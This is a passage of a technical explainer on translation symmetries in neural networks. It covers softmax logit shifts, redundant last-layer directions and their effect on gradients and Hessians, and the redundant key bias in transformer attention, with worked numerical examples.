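# Translation symmetries in neural networks: softmax shifts, mean subtraction and redundant biases

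## Networks whose weights can move without changing their output

A neural network uses many numbers set during training, called parameters, to turn an input such as an image or a sentence into an output such as a set of probabilities. It has a translation symmetry if its parameters can be shifted in some direction by any amount without changing the output on any input. Any classifier or language model that ends in a softmax, the function that produces its probabilities, has such symmetries, and some architectures have more elsewhere.

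Parameters can drift along these free directions during training because the training objective doesn't constrain them there. An analyst can also mistake a number read from a trained model for a fact about the model, when a shift could have given any other number without changing the output.

### From inputs to a loss

Most parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix (table) of weights and b is a list of biases. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus its own bias. Between linear layers, a network usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

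The last linear layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The average of this loss over the training data is L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters. To lower L, gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists the slope of L in each parameter, and subtracts a small multiple of it from θ. This multiple is set by the learning rate.

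A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each block reads the stream and adds its result to it. One part of the block, attention, uses linear layers to compute a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns each query's scores into weights for averaging the values. The other part is a small network of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Before each part reads the stream, a normalization layer rescales the vector. The common version, layer normalization, also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates. At the end, the output embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, maps the final vector to logits.

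### A shift of one hundred

A linear classifier with one input number x and two classes has logits z₁ = w₁x + b₁ and z₂ = w₂x + b₂. If w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0 and both biases are 1, the input x = 2 gives logits (2, 1). Their exponentials are about 7.389 and 2.718, so the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. If class one is correct, the loss is 0.313.

Adding 100 to both biases changes the logits from (2, 1) to (102, 101). This multiplies each exponential by e¹⁰⁰. The sum in the denominator grows by the same factor, so the factor cancels and the probabilities are still 0.731 and 0.269. They depend only on the difference between the logits, which is still 1.

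Adding 50 to both weights also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts both logits by the same amount for any given input. For x = 2 the logits are again 102 and 101. For x = 4 they change from 3 and 1 to 203 and 201. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a larger check with 10 classes, 1,000 random hidden vectors and 100 equivalent versions of the last layer, each combining such a shift with a change of coordinates. No probability changed by more than 3.43 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

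The general definition needs only a direction u in parameter space. The loss has a translation symmetry along u if

L(θ + αu) = L(θ) for every number α,

whatever the parameters θ and whatever the data. With the parameters in the order (w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂), the toy classifier has u = (0, 0, 1, 1) and u = (1, 1, 0, 0). Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, give the definition for directions of this kind, with ones on some subset of the parameters and zeros elsewhere. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023) allows any constant vector, which is the more useful form. It is easy to undercount these directions. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) leaves the softmax shift out of its analysis on the ground that it involves at most one degree of freedom. That is right for the logits of a single input,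 but a last layer with h inputs and a bias has h + 1 independent free directions.

The symmetries that matter here leave the network's output unchanged, which is a stronger condition than leaving the loss unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls these functional symmetries. Whether the softmax shift is one depends on whether the softmax counts as part of the network. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) treats the logits as the output and the softmax as part of the loss, so it lists the shift as a symmetry of the loss and not of the network. If the softmax is part of the network, the same shift is a functional symmetry. Training is the same under either definition, but the shift does change the raw logits, which matters to anyone reading them.

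### Two consequences for the slopes

The slope of the loss along u is the dot product u·∇L(θ): multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. In the equation above, the right-hand side does not contain α. Differentiating both sides in α and then setting α = 0 therefore gives

u·∇L(θ) = 0.

The gradient is orthogonal to u at every point. In the toy classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, as *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives in general. The bias slopes are therefore 0.731 − 1 = −0.269 and 0.269 − 0 = 0.269, and the weight slopes are these times x, or −0.538 and 0.538. Each pair adds up to zero, which is why gradient descent alone conserves certain sums of weights. Kunin and colleagues point out that the same holds for a gradient computed on a small random batch, so batch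 noise doesn't move the weights along u either.

For the other consequence, differentiate the defining equation in θ first. This gives ∇L(θ + αu) = ∇L(θ): the whole list of slopes stays the same all along the line. Differentiating that in α gives

H(θ)u = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the square table of second derivatives of the loss, and H times u is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along u. The equation says more than that the loss does not curve along u. It also says that a move along u leaves the slope in every other parameter alone. Nothing in the argument assumed that the gradient was zero, so the result holds at a random initialization as much as at a minimum.

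The loss has no slope or curvature in the direction that shifts all logits equally, so training does not push the logits back after such a shift. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) uses this to explain why all the logits of a model can shift together after training. The paper covers a method that trains a strong model on a mixture of its own logits and a weaker model's.

### Flat and almost flat

Since Hu = 0, the direction u is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. (The eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors.) But a zero eigenvalue does not imply a translation symmetry. The function w⁴ has zero second derivative at w = 0, yet it reaches 1 at w = 1. Nor is small curvature everywhere enough, since 0.000001·w² has almost no curvature anywhere and still reaches 1 at w = 1000. A translation symmetry is a much stronger condition, because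 the function must stay constant however far the weights move along u.

The distinction between exact and approximate symmetries matters because trained networks have enormous numbers of Hessian eigenvalues close to zero. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, studied the source of these eigenvalues in a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, with an activation function they could tune from linear to ReLU. The linear network has 400 eigenvalues of exactly zero at its minimum. When they added nonlinearity of strength ε, 20 of these stayed at zero and the other 380 rose, nearly all in proportion to ε². Those 380 correspond to symmetries that the nonlinearity breaks only weakly. When they put a softmax on the output of the linear network, the number of nonzero eigenvalues dropped from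 60 to 40. The 20 new zeros come from exact shift symmetries, one per hidden unit.

In larger networks, exact shifts make up a tiny fraction of the directions in which the weights can move. Kühn and Rosenow also trained a network of 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network has no biases and 128 units in its last hidden layer, so the softmax gives it 128 exact free directions, about 0.03 percent of the total (counted from the architecture, not measured). They attribute most of the near-zero curvature to weakly broken symmetries of the linear kind. Arjevani also starts from broken symmetry, but finds that symmetries of the weights generally do not capture the relevant structure. On either account, a near-zero eigenvalue is poor evidence of a translation symmetry.

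Training data can also make the loss flat in some directions. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it don't affect the training loss, but they will affect the output for an image where that pixel is lit. This flatness depends on the dataset, so it doesn't come from a symmetry of the network.

Zero eigenvalues due to symmetry can also be mistaken for signs of robustness and good generalization, which researchers often link to flat minima. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that these zeros are unavoidable and carry no such meaning, and that one has to remove the redundant directions before measuring how flat a solution is.

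### Adding is not multiplying

Neural networks have other continuous symmetries, which multiply weights instead of adding to them. If a single ReLU unit has output w₂·ReLU(w₁x), multiplying w₁ by a positive factor and dividing w₂ by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues call this rescale symmetry. They use the term scale symmetry when a group of weights is multiplied by a common factor and a later batch normalization layer cancels that factor by dividing by the spread of its inputs.

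A shift moves the parameters along a straight line, in the same direction from every starting point. Rescaling moves the pair (w₁, w₂) along a hyperbola, because the product w₁w₂ must stay fixed. Scale symmetry moves the weights along a ray from the origin, so the direction depends on the starting point.

This has consequences for training. Let x = 1, let the target be 1, and let the loss be ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) both output 2 and have loss 0.5. Their gradients are (1, 2) and (0.5, 4). After one step with learning rate 0.1 the outputs are 1.52 and 0.395, with losses of about 0.135 and 0.183. The two settings were the same function and after a single step they are not. The classifier with logits (102, 101), by contrast, has exactly the same gradient as the one with logits (2, 1), and gradient descent would carry the two along parallel paths forever, provided that nothing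 but the gradient enters the update. (Weight decay, a pull towards zero, is one thing that does enter in practice.)

In *Noether's Learning Dynamics*, Tanaka and Kunin (2021) show the effect of scale in a network of realistic size. They trained two copies of VGG11, an image classifier, with batch normalization, one from a standard initialization and the other from a rescaled version of it. The copies had the same initial loss but different learning curves. Tanaka and Kunin explain this by treating the parameters as a moving particle. Adding a constant vector to the particle's position does not change its velocity, but multiplying the position by 1 + s multiplies the squared speed by (1 + s)².

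Rescaling also constrains the Hessian less than a constant shift does. At (2, 1), the rescaling direction (2, −1) is orthogonal to the gradient (1, 2), but the Hessian maps it to (−1, 2) rather than zero. Kühn and Rosenow give the general identity, which has an extra term proportional to the gradient. A rescaling therefore guarantees a zero eigenvalue only where the gradient vanishes, while a constant shift guarantees one everywhere.

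### Shifts that depend on other weights

Some translations leave the output unchanged only in a direction that depends on another weight. For example, two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them compute w₂(w₁x + b₁) + b₂. If w₂ = 3, raising b₁ by 1 and lowering b₂ by 3 leaves the output unchanged, as does any multiple of that change, so the biases can move along a straight line while w₂ is fixed. If training then changes w₂ to 2, the direction of that line changes, because raising b₁ by 1 now requires lowering b₂ by 2.

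We therefore have to write u(θ) instead of u. The gradient constraint still holds, with u(θ)·∇L(θ) = 0 at every point. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for smooth families of transformations, so finding continuous symmetries amounts to finding direction fields orthogonal to every gradient.

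As with rescaling, the Hessian constraint has an extra term. It appears in the entry for w₂ and equals the slope of the loss in b₂. It arises because raising b₁ raises the hidden value that w₂ multiplies, which changes the slope of the loss in w₂. The loss still has no curvature along the line, but two networks that differ only by such a shift will generally learn w₂ at different speeds, and after that they compute different functions.

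Not every symmetry of this kind comes with a conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar show that a direction field is the gradient of a conserved quantity only if it is "closed", meaning that entry i changes with parameter j at the same rate as entry j changes with parameter i. A constant u is always closed. The direction for the bias pair is not, because its b₂ entry is −w₂, which changes with w₂, while its w₂ entry is always zero. A direction that depends on the parameters can still be closed. In their example of a network with output w₁·exp(2w₂)·x, adding g to w₂ while multiplying w₁ by exp(−2g) leaves the output unchanged. This symmetry combines a shift with a rescaling, and its direction (−2w₁, 1) is closed. It is the gradient of w₂ − w₁², which stays constant when gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

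## Adding a constant to every output logit

Adding 100 to both logits in the two-class example left the probabilities unchanged because the factor e¹⁰⁰ cancelled. The same happens with any number of classes. Conversely, if two logit vectors give the same probabilities, they can differ only by a constant added to every logit. That constant is therefore the only information about the logits that the softmax loses.

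### Same probabilities, same differences

Let **1** be the vector of n ones, where n is the number of classes or tokens, so that z + c**1** is z with c added to every entry. Softmax gives the same probabilities for z and z + c**1** because the factor eᶜ cancels, as e¹⁰⁰ did above.

For the converse, suppose that z and z′ give the same probabilities. In the ratio of two probabilities the denominators cancel, so

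log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ.

If z and z′ give the same softmax probabilities p, then log(pᵢ/pⱼ) equals both zᵢ − zⱼ and z′ᵢ − z′ⱼ. Hence z′ᵢ − zᵢ = z′ⱼ − zⱼ for every pair of classes i and j, so z′ is z with the same constant c added to every logit.

The probabilities thus determine the n − 1 differences between any one logit and the others, but not the constant added to all of them. With two classes, there is only one difference, and the University of Edinburgh course notes *w4a softmax and robust regressions* show that the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) with u = (w₁ − w₂)·x. Ordinary logistic regression needs only one weight vector because it fits the difference w₁ − w₂ directly.

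*The Z-loss* (2016) points out that the softmax is invariant to shifting the logits but not to scaling them. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the top probability from 0.665 to 0.867.

### From the logits to the last layer

Let h be the last hidden vector, with d coordinates, and let the last layer compute z = Wh + b. W has one row per class. Now change the parameters to

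W → W + **1**vᵀ and b → b + c**1**,

which adds the vector v to every row of W and the number c to every bias. The new logits are Wh + b + (v·h + c)**1**, so the probabilities are the same for every h. Kunin and colleagues describe the change column by column (a constant added to any one column of W), and Zhao and colleagues describe it row by row (one vector added to every row). Both descriptions cover the same d directions, and the bias adds one more. Since the layer has n(d + 1) parameters, the d + 1 flat directions are a fraction 1/n of them, which is exactly one class's share.

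The amount added to the logits, v·h + c, depends on h. Suppose d = 2 and three classes have weight rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1) and zero biases. The hidden vector (1, 2) gives logits (2, 1, 0), and the hidden vector (2, 0) gives (0, 2, 4). Adding v = (3, −1) to every row and c = 5 to every bias shifts the first input's logits by 6, to (8, 7, 6), and the second's by 11, to (11, 13, 15). The probabilities are still (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) for the first input and (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) for the second. But the logit of class 1, which was higher on the first input than on the second (2 against 0), is now lower (8 against 11).

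No other change to the last layer leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible h. If W′ and b′ give the same probabilities as W and b, then by the proof above the logits differ by some number κ(h) that is the same for all classes. The dot products of h with the change in row i and with the change in row 1 can therefore differ only by a constant, which comes from the biases. Since this holds for every h, the two rows must change by the same vector.

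On a finite dataset, the argument requires hidden vectors that point in enough different directions. Nwaigwe and Rychlik (2020), in *Convergence Rates for Multi-classs Logistic Regression Near Minimum*, consider a softmax layer without biases. If the inputs span only k of the d dimensions, the loss is constant along (n − 1)(d − k) further directions, which they call "wasted parameters". In the earlier example of a pixel that is black in every training image, adding the same constant to all n of its weights leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged on any data. Changes in the other n − 1 directions have no effect on the training images, but they do alter the predictions for a test image in which the pixel is not black.

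All of this assumes that W is used nowhere else in the network. Some language models also use W as their input embedding matrix, and in those models changing every row also changes the input to the first layer.

### The slopes and the curvature

For one example with correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the softmax probability pᵢ. The derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is therefore pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each sum to one, so these derivatives sum to zero.

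When class 2 is correct and the logits are (2, 1, 0), the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits are (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Multiplying these by each coordinate of h = (1, 2) gives the slopes for the weights. The slopes for the first column of W are the same as those for the logits, and the slopes for the second column are twice as large, so the slopes in each column sum to zero.

Differentiating pᵢ − yᵢ once more gives the Hessian with respect to the logits,

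Q = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The targets have dropped out. In the example the rows of Q are (0.223, −0.163, −0.060), (−0.163, 0.185, −0.022) and (−0.060, −0.022, 0.082). Each row sums to zero, which is the statement Q**1** = 0.

Q has no other null direction. For any change u of the logits, uᵀQu = Σpᵢuᵢ² − (Σpᵢuᵢ)², which is the variance of uᵢ when class i is drawn with probability pᵢ. The softmax gives every class a positive probability, so this variance is zero only if all the uᵢ are equal. A variance is never negative, so the loss is also convex in the logits.

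The Hessian of the average loss with respect to W is

H = E[Q ⊗ hhᵀ],

where E averages over the training examples and ⊗ is the Kronecker product: replace each entry Qᵢⱼ by the d × d block Qᵢⱼhhᵀ. Adding v to every row of W corresponds to the long vector **1** ⊗ v, and for each example

(Q ⊗ hhᵀ)(**1** ⊗ v) = (Q**1**) ⊗ (hhᵀv) = 0.

Appending a 1 to h includes the biases, giving the three-class layer nine parameters. Three independent directions in parameter space leave the softmax output unchanged. A single example leaves seven zero eigenvalues, because Q has rank two and hhᵀ has rank one. Three examples with linearly independent extended hidden vectors reduce the number to three, the minimum for any dataset. Nwaigwe and Rychlik prove more generally that if the inputs span all dimensions, the curvature is positive in every direction in which the columns of W keep a mean of zero.

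They also bound the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Q from below by the smallest probability. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.119 and 0.371 and the smallest probability is 0.090, so the bound holds, but their further claim of equality in suitable coordinates does not. As a classifier becomes confident, the curvature shrinks in the other directions too. For probabilities (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the two nonzero eigenvalues are about 0.001 and 0.003. A numerical spectrum would then show three small eigenvalues, only one of which comes from the symmetry.

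### Reference classes, sum-to-zero coding and Newton's method

This redundancy also appears in multinomial logistic regression, which is a softmax layer applied directly to the input features. Statisticians usually remove it by choosing one representative from each family of equivalent parameter settings.

One method makes some class the reference and fixes its parameters at zero. *Gradient boosting with vector-valued leafs* (2026) describes this as typical for linear models. Any fitted layer can take this form: subtract the reference row from every row, and likewise for the biases. The other method is centring, which subtracts the mean row so that every column of W sums to zero. In matrix form it multiplies W by I − (1/n)**11**ᵀ. Applied to the example, the two give these weights:

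| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Class 3 as reference | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Sum to zero | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

All three rows of the table describe the same classifier. In the last row, class 2 has zero weights because it responds to the features exactly as the average class does, not because the features are irrelevant to it. In the middle row, the weights of class 2 are relative to those of class 3.

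One reason a singular Hessian H matters is Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, Lorentzen's *_newton_solver.py* defines the step as the solution of H·step = −g, where g is the gradient. If H is singular, that equation does not have a unique solution.

For the logits alone, the equation in the example is Q·s = y − p. One solution is s = (0, 1/p₂, 0) = (0, 4.09, 0), and adding the same constant to every entry gives another, such as (100, 104.09, 100). In exact arithmetic, the method could take any of these steps and reach the same probabilities. But Q has no inverse, so a routine for inverting matrices may stop with an error. Alternatively, rounding may turn the zero eigenvalue into something like 10⁻¹⁷, and the routine then divides one rounding error by another and returns a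 step of arbitrary length along **1**. *UFLDL Tutorial_Softmax Regression*, a teaching text, warns of such numerical problems in a straightforward implementation. It adds that gradient descent has no trouble with local optima here, because the loss is still convex.

Either coding removes the null directions and makes the equation solvable if the data leave no others. A penalty on the size of the weights does the same, because it is smaller for one member of each family than for the rest.

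The choice of coding does affect how fast gradient descent converges. Nwaigwe and Rychlik point out that the speed depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which changes with the coordinates used for the n − 1 remaining degrees of freedom. For the logits (2, 1, 0), this ratio is about 3.1 in sum-to-zero coordinates that preserve lengths, 9.2 with class 3 as the reference, and 2.4 with class 1. These figures are for one input, so they show only that the choice of reference matters. Plain gradient descent never moves along the null direction, so leaving all three logits free also gives 3.1, and the redundancy that stops Newton's method does not slow gradient descent.

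Centring also makes the logits' covariance matrix singular, because centred logits always sum to zero. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), which is about adjusting a trained classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies, models the centred logits of each class as a Gaussian distribution. The usual formula for a Gaussian density inverts the covariance matrix, so it doesn't apply here, and one has to work in n − 1 dimensions from the start.

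### When the hidden states can change too

So far the hidden vectors have stayed fixed. If the earlier layers can change as well, many more networks have the same output. Choose an invertible matrix M, replace every hidden vector h by h′ = Mh, and replace W by

W′ = WM⁻¹ + **1**vᵀ.

The matrices M and M⁻¹ cancel, and the logits change only by the common shift v·h′. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that, under certain conditions, two softmax layers with the same probabilities must be related in this way. The proof subtracts the logit of class 1 from every other logit, which removes the unknown shift κ(h) and leaves only ordinary dot products, which determine M uniquely. If the layers have biases, the hidden vectors can also move by a constant vector t, provided the biases change by −WM⁻¹t to compensate. Unlike the softmax shift, this translation leaves every logit unchanged.

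One condition is that the differences between the rows of W span all d dimensions, which requires at least d + 1 classes. With 10 classes and 100 hidden coordinates, at most nine differences are independent, so at least 91 directions of the hidden space have no effect on any probability, and M cannot be unique. The condition is much easier to satisfy in language models, which usually have far more tokens than hidden coordinates. The paper's numerical check of equivalent last layers confirms only that such transformations leave the probabilities unchanged, and does not test uniqueness.

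Changing v and c only requires new values in the last layer, but changing M requires earlier layers that can output Mh instead of h. A ReLU or normalization layer just before the last layer rules out most matrices M. The paper's theorem applies to any two networks whose outputs agree, however different their weights, so it does not imply that a given architecture has all d² degrees of freedom in M.

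A second theorem in the paper covers approximate agreement. It assumes that the raw logits of two models are close and concludes that their hidden vectors are close after a linear map. Two models with identical probabilities can badly violate this assumption because their logits can differ by a common shift. Centring both sets of logits before comparing them removes this problem.

### Which losses keep the symmetry

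A common shift of size c changes the loss at a rate equal to the sum of the slopes in all the logits. If that sum is zero for every logit vector, the loss is constant under the shift, and if it is nonzero anywhere, the symmetry fails. This gives a quick test for other losses:

| Output and loss | Slope in logit i | Sum of slopes | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with cross-entropy | pᵢ − yᵢ | 0 | free |
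| Softmax with label smoothing | pᵢ − ỹᵢ | 0 | free |
| Softmax with distillation at temperature T | (pᵢ − qᵢ)/T | 0 | free |
| One sigmoid per class | σ(zᵢ) − yᵢ | Σσ(zᵢ) − Σyᵢ | changes the loss |
| Squared error on logits | zᵢ − tᵢ | Σzᵢ − Σtᵢ | changes the loss |
| Soft-capping at s, then softmax | (pᵢ − yᵢ)(1 − tanh²(zᵢ/s)) | not zero in general | changes the loss |

Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a value such as 0.9 and spreads the rest over the other classes. The smoothed targets ỹᵢ still sum to one, so Nwaigwe and Rychlik's proof of shift invariance covers them. They also show that the loss has a minimum whenever every target is positive, while with hard labels the weights may grow forever without reaching a minimum. With targets (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) on a single input, the loss is smallest when the first logit is log 18 ≈ 2.89 above the other two,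 and adding the same constant to all three logits does not change the loss.

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities q of a teacher network. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σqᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), where p are the student's probabilities. This loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant c to all of either network's logits leaves it unchanged. The same holds when the logits are divided by a temperature T, since every logit then shifts by c/T. Matching the student's logits zᵢ to the teacher's logits tᵢ by squared error breaks the symmetry. Shifting the student's logits by c adds cΣ(zᵢ − tᵢ) + nc²/2 to a loss of ½Σ(zᵢ − tᵢ)², so the student has to learn the mean of the teacher's logits on every input, although that mean has no effect on the teacher's predictions. Squared error between probabilities would keep the symmetry.

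A separate sigmoid for each class suits problems in which several labels can be correct at once. Each probability then depends on the value of its own logit. The logits (2, 1, 0) give 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5, and adding 6 to all of them raises every probability above 0.99.

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged because the exponential turns the constant into a common factor, which division cancels. Forcing the probabilities to sum to one is not enough to produce this symmetry. The logistic-softmax, studied in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2023), divides each sigmoid by the sum of all the sigmoids, so its outputs also sum to one, but they change when the logits shift. For logits (2, 1, 0) it gives 0.417, 0.346 and 0.237. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which match the softmax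 values to three decimals. The paper proves that the function approaches the softmax as the subtracted constant grows. This happens because σ(u) is almost exactly eᵘ when u is very negative.

Soft-capping replaces each logit z by s·tanh(z/s), so no logit can exceed s in size. This changes logits little when they are small in size compared with s, so the symmetry holds approximately for them. But with s = 30, shifting the logits (2, 1, 0) by 100 gives (102, 101, 100), which the cap turns into about (29.933, 29.929, 29.924). The probabilities are then nearly equal at 0.335, 0.333 and 0.332. Adding a constant after the cap would still leave the probabilities unchanged, but no parameter of the last layer can do this. Some language-model trainers also add a penalty called z-loss to the cross-entropy, which also makes the loss depend on the common level of the logits. This penalty is unrelated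 to the loss proposed in *The Z-loss*, which is invariant to shifts and scaling.

### Subtracting the maximum

Software for computing the softmax uses the symmetry on purpose. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so exp(z) overflows once z reaches 89. The harmless-looking logits (102, 101) would give infinity divided by infinity. The standard remedy is to find the largest logit m and compute

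pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m).

Subtracting the largest logit m from every logit is a common shift with c = −m, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic. For (102, 101), the exponentials are now 1 and 0.368, and the probabilities are still 0.731 and 0.269. No exponential can exceed 1, and at least one equals 1, so the denominator lies between 1 and n and is never zero. The exponentials of very negative shifted logits may round to zero, which does not harm the probabilities. Cross-entropy needs log pᵢ, so software computes it directly as zᵢ − m − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m) to avoid taking the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero.

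Subtracting the mean instead of the maximum would also leave the softmax output unchanged, but it protects less well against overflow. The logits (300, 0, 0) have mean 100, so the largest becomes 200, and exp(200) still overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. The maximum has to be computed separately for each input from its own logits, and subtracting it during the calculation doesn't change W or b.

Subtracting the maximum logit can't restore digits lost to earlier rounding. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so adding 100 million to the logits (2, 1) rounds both to the same value. Subtracting the maximum then gives (0, 0) and probabilities of one half each. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers near 300 are 2 apart, so a difference of 1 between two logits can disappear.

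## Adding a constant to attention scores, and the redundant key bias

A transformer also uses the softmax in every attention layer to turn each query's scores into weights over the keys. Adding the same number to all of one query's scores leaves those weights unchanged, for the same reason as at the output. In the standard design, the trained biases of the linear layer that computes the keys do nothing except add such a number.

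### One attention head, term by term

An attention layer contains several heads, each with its own weights. For the vector xᵢ at position i, write qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kᵢ = W_K xᵢ for a head's query and key without their biases b_Q and b_K. The score that the query at position i gives to position j is

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ + b_Q)·(kⱼ + b_K)/√d,

where d is now the number of coordinates in a key. The softmax for query i runs over all positions j that the query can see.

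Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

(qᵢ + b_Q)·(kⱼ + b_K) = qᵢ·kⱼ + b_Q·kⱼ + qᵢ·b_K + b_Q·b_K.

Neither qᵢ·b_K nor b_Q·b_K depends on the key index j. For a given query, they add the same number to every score, and the softmax removes it. These are the only two terms that contain b_K, so the key bias has no effect on the attention weights.

Without biases or division by √d, the query q = (1, 1) and the keys (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1) give scores of (2, 1, 0) and weights of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). A key bias of (3, −1) adds q·b_K = 2 to each score, which gives (4, 3, 2) and the same weights. A query bias of (0, −1) instead adds −1, 0 and 1 to the three original scores. They all become 1, so the query attends equally to all three positions.

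The query bias matters because b_Q·kⱼ depends on j. It multiplies the unnormalized weight of position j by exp(b_Q·kⱼ/√d), so the head attends more to some keys whatever the query is. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) use this effect in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. They train a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters with untrained query biases drawn at random for each batch. The model can then amplify attention to a class of tokens by aligning their keys with the mean of those biases. They introduced the biases to break the rotational symmetry of a head without biases, in which rotating all queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. An untrained key bias could not have broken this symmetry, because the softmax would have removed its effect.

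The key bias acts like the shift in the last layer, where adding one vector v to every row of W shifted all logits by v·h. In attention, the keys correspond to the rows of W and the query to h, so adding b_K to every key shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount, which depends on the query.

The slopes behave differently in the two cases, however. Let gᵢⱼ be the slope of the loss in the score sᵢⱼ. Shifting all the scores of query i together leaves the loss unchanged, so Σⱼ gᵢⱼ = 0 for each i. The slope in b_K is

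Σᵢ (Σⱼ gᵢⱼ)(qᵢ + b_Q)/√d = 0.

In the last layer, the slopes in each column of W sum to zero, but the individual slopes are usually nonzero. For b_K, the slope of every entry is zero, so plain gradient descent leaves b_K at its initial value. Adam, an optimizer that rescales each slope, can still change b_K by magnifying the rounding errors that appear in place of an exact zero. Each head therefore has d flat directions, one for each entry of b_K. BERT-base, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads and 64 coordinates per head, has 9,216 of them.

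### Tests on trained models

The original definition of attention has no biases, but several later implementations added them, including those of BERT and the Vision Transformer. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) pointed this out in *Multi-Head Attention*. They wrote out the four terms of the attention score with biases and concluded that one can always disable the key bias without any consequence.

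*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) shows the redundancy in training. Its method adapts a pretrained model to a task by training only the model's biases and a new output layer. In BERT, the key biases did not change, while the query biases were among those that changed most. BERT-base has as many query biases as key biases, and each group makes up only about 0.01 percent of its parameters. Training the query biases raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 62.1 with the pretrained weights frozen to 76.6.

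Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) also proved the redundancy, in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, and credited Cordonnier and colleagues with reporting it independently. They tested it more directly by overwriting the biases of trained models, using the base and large versions of the language models RoBERTa and BART. They set every entry of the key, query or value biases to 0, to 1, to 10 or to a random number between −5 and 5. They fed each model 100 sentences from the Wikipedia article on machine learning and recorded the largest change in any coordinate of the final hidden states, rounded up to a power of ten.

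For the key biases, the result was 10⁻⁴ in RoBERTa-base and 10⁻⁵ in the other three models, whatever the new values were. For the query and value biases, it ranged from 1 to 100. In exact arithmetic, changing the key biases would have had no effect. Namazifar and colleagues attribute the nonzero result to rounding errors, which grow over many coordinates and layers. In their software, even the softmaxes of (0.1, 0.2) and (5.1, 5.2) differ by around 10⁻⁹.

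They also put random biases between −5 and 5 into versions of RoBERTa-large trained for three classification tasks, with these accuracies:

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (two classes) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| MNLI (three classes) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.410 | 0.318 |
| QQP (two classes) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.643 | 0.368 |

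With random value biases, the model does no better on MNLI than guessing among three equally common classes. A value bias is added unchanged to the head's output because the attention weights sum to one.

Overwriting the biases in a trained model cannot show whether they affect training, so Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa-base from scratch with and without key biases, three times each. Each run lasted 50,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

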